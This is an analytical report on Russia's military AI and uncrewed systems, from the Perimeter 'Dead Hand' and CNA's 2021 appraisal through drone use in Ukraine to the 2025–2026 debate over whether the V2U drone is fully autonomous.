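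Russia has a much older automated system, Perimeter, known as the "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union built and analysts believe is still in use. Leaders switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors detect a nuclear attack and the leadership can no longer act, it can order a retaliatory launch. It is believed to be only semi-automatic, because a human crew supposedly compares the sensor data with the authority it has received before any launch.

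Edmonds and his colleagues see Perimeter as evidence that Russia prefers semi-automatic systems, though it is sometimes taken as proof that Russia would trust a machine with nuclear war. The system is also meant to discourage a hasty launch, since a president who knows that retaliation is assured has less reason to act on an uncertain warning. Their account of the crew rests on a 2017 publication by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, and outsiders cannot check how much the crew could decide.

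Poseidon is a nuclear-armed underwater drone designed to destroy coastal targets in retaliation, and a converted submarine, the *Belgorod*, is to carry several. Edmonds and colleagues could not establish whether it uses machine learning. They list it with four other weapons that Putin promoted in a March 2018 speech, and describe the AI or autonomy aspect of all five as "guidance". The designer of one of them, the Avangard glide vehicle, said that it works out its route before launch and that even the Russians do not know which route it will take. This is autonomy in flight, which ordinary ballistic missiles also have, since they guide themselves after launch. The most important decision, whether to fire, is made outside the weapon.

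### The 150 systems

In June 2021 the JAIC's director, Groen, told Tadjdeh that the report had identified more than 150 AI-enabled military systems in various stages of development. The number presumably comes from the report's long appendix of Russian systems. It is not a count of intelligent weapons, though readers could easily mistake it for one.

The 2021 report's appendix includes any system that somebody had linked to AI or autonomous activity, a threshold the authors call low. They also "cast a wide net" in a shorter table of systems because they wanted to map the whole field, and they warn that many news reports claimed "AI components" but gave almost no detail. The appendix includes a remotely operated underwater vehicle, a drone for oil and gas companies, and a planned family of combat drones from the aircraft maker MiG that nobody outside the company had seen. It also sorts systems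 by stage of development, but these stages come from announcements by manufacturers, military personnel and journalists.

Even where the report gives more detail, it is often hard to identify the AI. The Msta-SM howitzer is called "robotised" largely because it exchanges data automatically with command posts and radars. The POM-3 landmine uses a sensor in the ground to detect footsteps, and an algorithm is supposed to distinguish a soldier carrying equipment from a civilian such as a farmer. Edmonds and colleagues note that sea mines have long identified ships by their recorded signatures, so it is unclear what AI adds. They also question what assumptions about people the algorithm must rely on, since a farmer carrying a heavy load could be hard to tell from a soldier.

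The appendix is therefore a useful guide to where Russia was putting its effort, with activity in the air, on land and at sea, but it cannot support a comparison of Russian and American strength in AI. According to CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024), it was still often difficult to tell whether the defence ministry had used AI-enabled weapons, including in Ukraine.

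### Okhotnik, Marker and the "swarm"

In three of the best-known Russian projects, announcements went well beyond what was demonstrated. Okhotnik is a stealthy combat drone weighing about 20 tonnes. Marker is an experimental ground robot from the Advanced Research Foundation. The "swarm" was a group of drones in Kavkaz-2020, a large military exercise.

| Project | What Russia had shown or reported doing by spring 2021 | What officials or developers claimed or planned |
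|---|---|---|
| Okhotnik | Flew with a crewed Su-57 fighter in September 2019 | Take orders from the Su-57's pilot, launch hypersonic missiles, enter service from 2024 |
| Marker | Demonstrated on video how a soldier can pick its target by aiming a rifle | Work in groups of five, obey spoken commands, act far from its operator |
| Kavkaz-2020 "swarm" | Several types of drone operated as one group | First use of a drone swarm against enemy forces |

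The 2019 flight was an important step towards a "loyal wingman", a drone that accompanies a crewed fighter and takes orders from its pilot. But a drone can fly beside a fighter without obeying its pilot or making decisions. The CNA appendix listed Okhotnik as a "fielded prototype" in 2021, although Nadibaidze cites a TASS report from that December that the maker was only just rolling out the "first flight prototype". An Okhotnik had reached the front by October 2024, but hardly as a loyal wingman. A Russian fighter shot it down over eastern Ukraine that month, apparently after its operators had lost control of it.

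Marker was always meant as a test bed, so its slow progress is less surprising. In October 2021 a Russian government newspaper reported that it had patrolled the Vostochny spaceport by itself, using computer vision and sensors to avoid obstacles. That is a test of navigation, but a spaceport is far more orderly than a battlefield. In early 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, a former deputy prime minister, announced that four Markers had arrived in the Donbas, though this did not show that they could fight there.

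The swarm claim is the weakest of the three. In a swarm, robots solve a problem together, for example by dividing up an area and adjusting when one is lost. Several crews can fly drones towards the same place without this cooperation. Edmonds and colleagues could not tell how many drones took part in Kavkaz-2020 or whether they formed a real swarm. They concluded that Russia did not yet appear able to produce the fully autonomous military vehicles that the foundation imagined.

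Nadibaidze reached a similar conclusion a few months later, finding that Russia was better at automation and remote control than at machine learning, that most of its uncrewed vehicles were still in development and that those in use were remotely operated. Her findings support CNA's but are not fully independent of them, because she cites a Chatham House volume whose first-listed author is Bendett for the point about remote operation, and cites the 2021 report itself elsewhere. She also mentions a 2014 defence ministry target to make 30% of combat power robotic, or partly or fully autonomous, by 2025, which gives some idea of how far equipment lagged behind plans.

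### Rules for autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on particular types of arms. Russia attended every meeting in person until September 2020, when it stayed away after trying to postpone the session to 2021. It consistently opposed new binding rules. According to Edmonds and colleagues, it mainly argued that there was no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, and that the weapons did not exist yet. Russian diplomats also feared that a ban would hold back civilian technology.

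Russia accepted that people should keep control and suggested "meaningful human control" as a possible point of agreement. The authors doubted that countries could agree on what "meaningful" meant without politics dominating the discussion.

The claim that such weapons do not exist appears to conflict with what Russian officials say at home. Nadibaidze points out that Shoigu announced in 2021 that Russia had begun producing robots able to fight by themselves. The Russian delegation could reconcile the two statements by insisting that the talks cover only "fully autonomous" systems. If that term is defined strictly enough, no current weapon qualifies, and Russia can keep building the weapons it has.

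The United States also opposed binding rules, but Edmonds and colleagues thought that only Russia was unwilling even to help define the problem. They expected Russia to keep resisting limits as long as autonomous systems remained a budget priority.

That forecast has held up well. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the United States and Russia both looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia then stalled the opening day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

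The conference works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final document. The governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Its content and legal status are still open, so Russia can object again if other countries try to make it binding.

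## What Edmonds and Bendett expected in Ukraine and what happened

Edmonds and Bendett's first paper on Ukraine forecast which uncrewed systems Russia might use if it attacked, judging mainly by what it had used in earlier wars. The JAIC sponsored the paper, as it had the 2021 report, and CNA cleared it for release on 2 February 2022, about three weeks before the invasion. Four months into the war, *Russian Military Autonomy in Ukraine* (Bendett and Edmonds 2022) described the systems that had appeared so far. *Russia's Use of Uncrewed Systems in Ukraine* (Edmonds and Bendett 2023) made a fuller comparison with the forecast after a year of fighting.

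Edmonds and Bendett's forecast relied heavily on the Russian defence ministry and the Russian press. By 2023 they were also reading Telegram channels run by Russian drone operators and volunteers, who complained freely about the army. Both sides were using social media as a weapon, so Edmonds and Bendett looked for several independent sources and tried to confirm a video's time and location before relying on it.

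### Lessons from Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh

Russia entered the Syrian civil war in 2015, and its drones eventually flew there more often than its crewed aircraft. The defence ministry counted 23,000 drone flights and 140,000 flight hours by July 2018, or about six hours a flight. The drones watched insurgents and found targets for artillery and aircraft.

Ground robots had a more mixed record. Russian engineers rated the Uran-6 mine-clearing vehicle highly, but the armed Uran-9 had communication and firing problems, and its operators struggled to keep track of what was happening around it.

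The insurgents also flew commercial quadcopters (small drones with four rotors), which were hard to detect and cost far less than the missiles needed to shoot them down. The Russian defence ministry announced in 2019 that it would start buying quadcopters, and in January 2021 it confirmed mass purchases for all its services.

In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan used armed drones and loitering munitions to overwhelm the Armenian forces. Edmonds and Bendett thought the main lesson for Russia was that it needed such weapons too. Until shortly before 2022, Russia's drones could find targets, but very few could attack them.

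### From the drone to the gun

Russia therefore relied on drones to direct other weapons, as it had in eastern Ukraine in 2014 and 2015, when it denied taking part in the war and kept its air force out of it. This combination of drones and weapons is called the reconnaissance-fire complex at the tactical level and the reconnaissance-strike complex at the operational level, where the weapon may be a long-range missile.

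In April 2022 a source told the state news agency RIA Novosti how Russian forces used one against Ukrainian rocket launchers. A drone finds a launcher, and an automatic link sends the launcher's position to a command post. The commander decides whether to attack and assigns an artillery battery. The drone's crew can then see where the shells land, so the gunners can correct their aim or stop if they have destroyed the target.

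Speed is essential because a launcher can drive away. Accuracy matters too, and the Orlan-30 drone can help by pointing a laser at the target for a guided shell to follow. The older Orlan-10, which has a range of up to 120 kilometres, does most of the ordinary spotting. It was the most common model in a prewar fleet of about 2,000 drones.

Little of this was visible in the first weeks of the invasion. Edmonds and Bendett think the main reason was the political decision to rush for Kyiv in the belief that Ukraine would quickly collapse. Planners who expected a short war probably saw little need to organise large numbers of drones.

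Once the war settled into a long artillery contest, Russian forces began to work much more as their military journals had described. They could coordinate drones and guns well when they had enough ammunition, but they were slow, so mobile targets often had time to escape. According to some Russian accounts, footage from their quadcopters went no higher than the battalion, while the Ukrainians sent live video to higher headquarters that could order a strike much faster. The automatic link to a command post that the RIA source had assumed was evidently missing in many units. Edmonds and Bendett also blamed the delays on a shortage of armed drones, which can attack a target as soon as they find it.

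### The forecast and the outcome

| Type of system | Forecast, February 2022 | Outcome by March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance drones | A large role, especially in finding targets | Central to Russian artillery |
| Armed drones | A limited role for Orion; useful new strike power from armed Forposts and Orlan-10s | Scarce, and mostly confined to surveillance |
| Loitering munitions | KUB and Lancet available for use | Several hundred used by October 2022, by Russian count |
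| Ground vehicles | Limited use, mainly to clear mines | A few mine-clearing and inspection robots; no confirmed combat robots |
| Sea vehicles | Limited use, mainly against mines | One possible attack by a drone boat |
| Quadcopters | The army buying its own | Thousands of Chinese commercial models, many from volunteers |
| Iranian drones | No forecast | Extensive use from autumn 2022 |

The 2023 paper ends with a matrix of 31 systems and technologies, 17 of them present in Ukraine and 14 absent. Edmonds and Bendett found "few surprises" in the types of platform. But the matrix is an imperfect test of the February forecast, because it draws on their wider prewar research. It lists the nuclear-armed Poseidon and a humanoid robot called Fedor as absent, though the forecast mentioned neither. Of the 18 systems in the forecast, the matrix marks 12 as present and one, an underwater vehicle, as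 absent. It omits the other five.

Twelve is a respectable result, but most of these systems were already in service and had flown in Syria or eastern Ukraine. It was harder to predict how many Russia would have and how much they would matter. In February, Edmonds and Bendett wrote that arming the Orlan-10 and the larger Forpost gave Russia a significant ability to attack ground targets. By July, they had found only a few videos of Forposts or Orions in use. Both had worked well over Syria, but they were vulnerable to Ukrainian air defences, and Russia had too few to risk. The ministry had claimed only about 20 Orions at the start of 2021. Russian media showed the armed Orlan-10 a few times that summer, then hardly at all.

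Edmonds and Bendett's caution about ground robots was better founded. The Uran-6 appeared mostly in staged videos, while human sappers probably did most of the mine clearing. Evgeny Dudorov, who runs a Russian robotics company, said the army was generally unwilling to use anything in the war that it had not tested on its training grounds. There was also no sign by July 2022 of the drone swarms Russia had boasted about before the invasion.

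### Chinese quadcopters and Iranian drones

The biggest surprise was how much both armies came to depend on small commercial drones, especially the Mavic, made by the Chinese company DJI. The February paper had repeated the ministry's announcement of mass quadcopter purchases. But there was little evidence of those quadcopters when the invasion began, and Russian soldiers flew Mavics instead. This was the forecast's clearest failure, and it came from assuming the army would have the drones the ministry had announced.

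Volunteers filled the gap. WarGonzo, a Telegram channel with more than 1.3 million followers, published a list of the drone models it wanted and asked for donations. DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, so volunteers looked for its drones in Eastern Europe, Asia and other former Soviet states. In September, about 300 operators and enthusiasts attended Dronnitsa, a training event in Nizhny Novgorod that lasted several days. Training was a concern because some Russians claimed that operators lost a third of their quadcopters on the first or second mission. In November, volunteers complained that customs officers were holding up their imports, and the customs service responded publicly the next day.

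Some Russian soldiers described themselves as "blind kittens" because they could not see even a few kilometres ahead. Edmonds and Bendett think poor awareness of the battlefield was one of several causes of the Russian defeat near Kharkiv that September.

Edmonds and Bendett give several reasons why Russian industry could not supply the drones. The defence ministry admitted in September 2022 that most Russian models did not meet its requirements, mainly because of weak electronics and sensors. Manufacturers could build prototypes but struggled to mass-produce them. They also competed with each other and communicated poorly. The director of one supply organisation suggested manufacturers had lacked either the resources or direct government orders to make small quadcopters. The lack of central direction is surprising because the state dominates Russia's technology industry.

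In late 2022 the state arms maker Almaz-Antey unveiled a quadcopter called the Dobrynya, and Russian drone enthusiasts recognised its frame as that of a Chinese racing drone. The company replied that the frame and software were Russian but acknowledged that the camera, antennas and video transmitter were Chinese. CAST, a prominent Moscow defence think tank, argued that copying a good foreign design was sensible. It blamed the country's highest authorities for failing since the spring to mobilise industry for mass production.

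Russia bought drones from Iran for longer-range attacks. The most important was the Shahed-136, a loitering munition that reportedly cost about $20,000 and could fly hundreds of kilometres. Russia used Shaheds against Ukrainian armour and artillery near Kharkiv, and then against power stations and other civilian energy infrastructure. By some accounts, Ukraine shot down as many as three-quarters of the first batch. Even so, Edmonds and Bendett expected Russia to be able to step up its attacks with a planned factory at Yelabuga, in central Russia, that could make at least 6,000 Iranian-designed drones.

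### Whether the KUB and Lancet used AI

The KUB set off an international debate in the first weeks of the war, when photographs from Ukraine showed KUBs that had apparently crashed without exploding. The manufacturer had said in 2019 that AI was part of its drones' operating systems. If that was true of the KUB, Russia might have been letting software choose whom to kill. The same question arose about the Lancet in June 2022, when Russia acknowledged using it, because its makers advertised it as "highly autonomous" in identifying and destroying targets.

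Bendett and Edmonds declined to say whether either weapon used AI in Ukraine, because there was too little technical evidence. Video was not enough to tell, since a munition diving at a vehicle looks much the same whether a person or a program picked it as the target. They hoped more facts would emerge as Russia used more of the weapons.

According to the 2023 paper, Russian experts said the Lancet worked best with a surveillance drone, which flew higher, found the target and sent its coordinates to the Lancet's operators. The operators then steered the munition into position by hand. This suggests that people usually chose the targets, whatever the software could do in the final seconds, which doesn't fit well with the makers' advertising.

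### Bendett's reassessment

Russia's poor start to the invasion embarrassed many Western analysts of its military. In June 2022, Bendett acknowledged in *To Robot or Not to Robot?* (2022) that Russian drones had performed weakly or hardly appeared in the first two months, which led some to conclude that analysts had overrated them. But he thought the later fighting, in which drones constantly directed artillery, was close to what Russia had practised, and that analysts had correctly understood Russia's commitment to uncrewed systems.

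This defence is fair but limited, because a country can be committed to a technology and still use it badly. Bendett's explanation for the early losses is more useful. In the Russian exercises he had followed, the drones always found the enemy and the enemy rarely fought back. The opponents were often "saboteurs" rather than regular troops, and even large exercises with anti-drone defences were probably scripted. He contrasted this with the American use of a "red team", a unit whose job is to beat the main force. He also suggested that Russian crews had trained for opponents like those in Syria and underestimated Ukraine's air defences.

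The same criticism applies to the flight statistics in the February forecast. They show that Russian crews had a lot of practice, but it was against insurgents who could do little about a drone overhead. In Ukraine, a DJI quadcopter typically lasted several days or several missions.

Bendett later went further in *How Ukraine Became the World's Most Recorded War*, an interview apparently from late 2025. He told Jacobsen that nobody before 2022 had anticipated this kind of war. His example was first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that usually carry explosives and that a pilot steers through video goggles. They had barely come up in prewar discussions, and both sides now use them in enormous numbers.

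### Russian drones in 2025 and 2026

Edmonds's published work on the subject appears to end with the March 2023 paper, so the later revisions are Bendett's and other people's.

The judgement about production has proved the least accurate. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), the transcript of a public event, Bendett estimated that Russia probably used up to 4 million drones in 2024. Most of these were presumably small and disposable, unlike the 2,000 or so it had before the war, but the increase is still immense. Sputnik's *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025* (2026) quotes a deputy defence minister as saying in July 2026 that deliveries to the army had more than doubled compared with 2025. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the ministry had overstated its drone purchases before.

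Ukrainian officials also describe rapid growth, though they have their own reasons to stress the threat. Литвин (2026), in *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу*, reports a warning from Ukraine's commander-in-chief that Russia planned to make 1,000 drones a day. The commander probably meant larger models, because that rate would yield fewer than 400,000 a year. Fratsyvir (2026), in *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*, reports that President Zelensky said the $12 billion was planned for 2027, citing internal Russian documents obtained by Ukrainian intelligence.

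Edmonds and Bendett were right about the Iranian designs. Russia now makes the Shahed domestically under the name Geran, has developed a jet-powered version and can launch several hundred in one attack. Their point about quadcopters still held in 2025, when Bendett said Russia had not managed to replace DJI's drones.

Volunteers have become a regular source of new weapons. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) describes how civilian engineers try out designs in "garage" projects and the state then pays to mass-produce those that work in combat. Private schools train the operators and pass their complaints back to the engineers. But Russia still depends on foreign parts. Bondar counted 705 components suitable for AI, such as processors, memory and sensors, in Russian uncrewed systems, and more than half came from US-based companies. Sanctions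 have made these parts harder to get but have not stopped production.

FPV drones have also partly solved the problem of slow targeting. In 2023 Edmonds and Bendett expected that shortening the time between finding a target and hitting it would require larger armed drones, but a pilot near the front can now attack with a cheap FPV drone. Russia was the first to use large numbers of fibre-optic FPV drones, against Ukrainian troops in its Kursk region in 2024. The cable carries the pilot's commands, so radio jamming has no effect. Ground robots are also more common than in 2023, but they mostly carry supplies, lay or clear mines, or blow themselves up, and few of them shoot.

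Moscow has also dealt with some of the organisational complaints. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) describes a separate branch of the armed forces for drones. Russia announced it in December 2024, after Ukraine had created its own, and formally established it in November 2025. The branch is meant to centralise command and supply, develop tactics and place drone battalions inside artillery and engineering brigades. The volunteers at Dronnitsa had asked for much of this in 2022, when small drones had no established place in the army. Ireneusz Kulesza, a Polish analyst, has identified at least eight drone brigades. His chart of the command structure doesn't show whether a battalion's video now reaches the artillery any faster.

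How far Russian drones act on their own is less clear. In May 2025 Bendett said Russian AI mostly helped with the last part of an attack. An operator flies the drone and approves a target, and the software then follows that target even if jamming cuts the connection. He said Russians called any group of drones a "swarm", almost always with at least one operator per drone.

Bondar thinks Russia has since gone further with a drone called the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run AI software, but no equipment for an operator to control the drones. The drones also appeared to choose their own targets and to coordinate in groups by recognising markings on one another. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, and that it has kept doing so despite civilian casualties. Bendett was more cautious in his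 interview with Jacobsen. He said that nearly everything known about the V2U comes from Ukrainian sources, and that fully autonomous swarms had not yet appeared.

A missing radio is strong evidence that nobody approves the target during the flight. It doesn't prove that software chooses the target, because a drone can also fly to coordinates entered before launch, as a Shahed does. Bondar's conclusion therefore depends on the reports of how the V2U behaves. Still, examining captured hardware provides the kind of technical evidence that Bendett and Edmonds lacked for the KUB and the Lancet. If the reports of coordinated groups are also correct, Russia has at least a simple form of the swarm technology listed as absent in the 2023 matrix.
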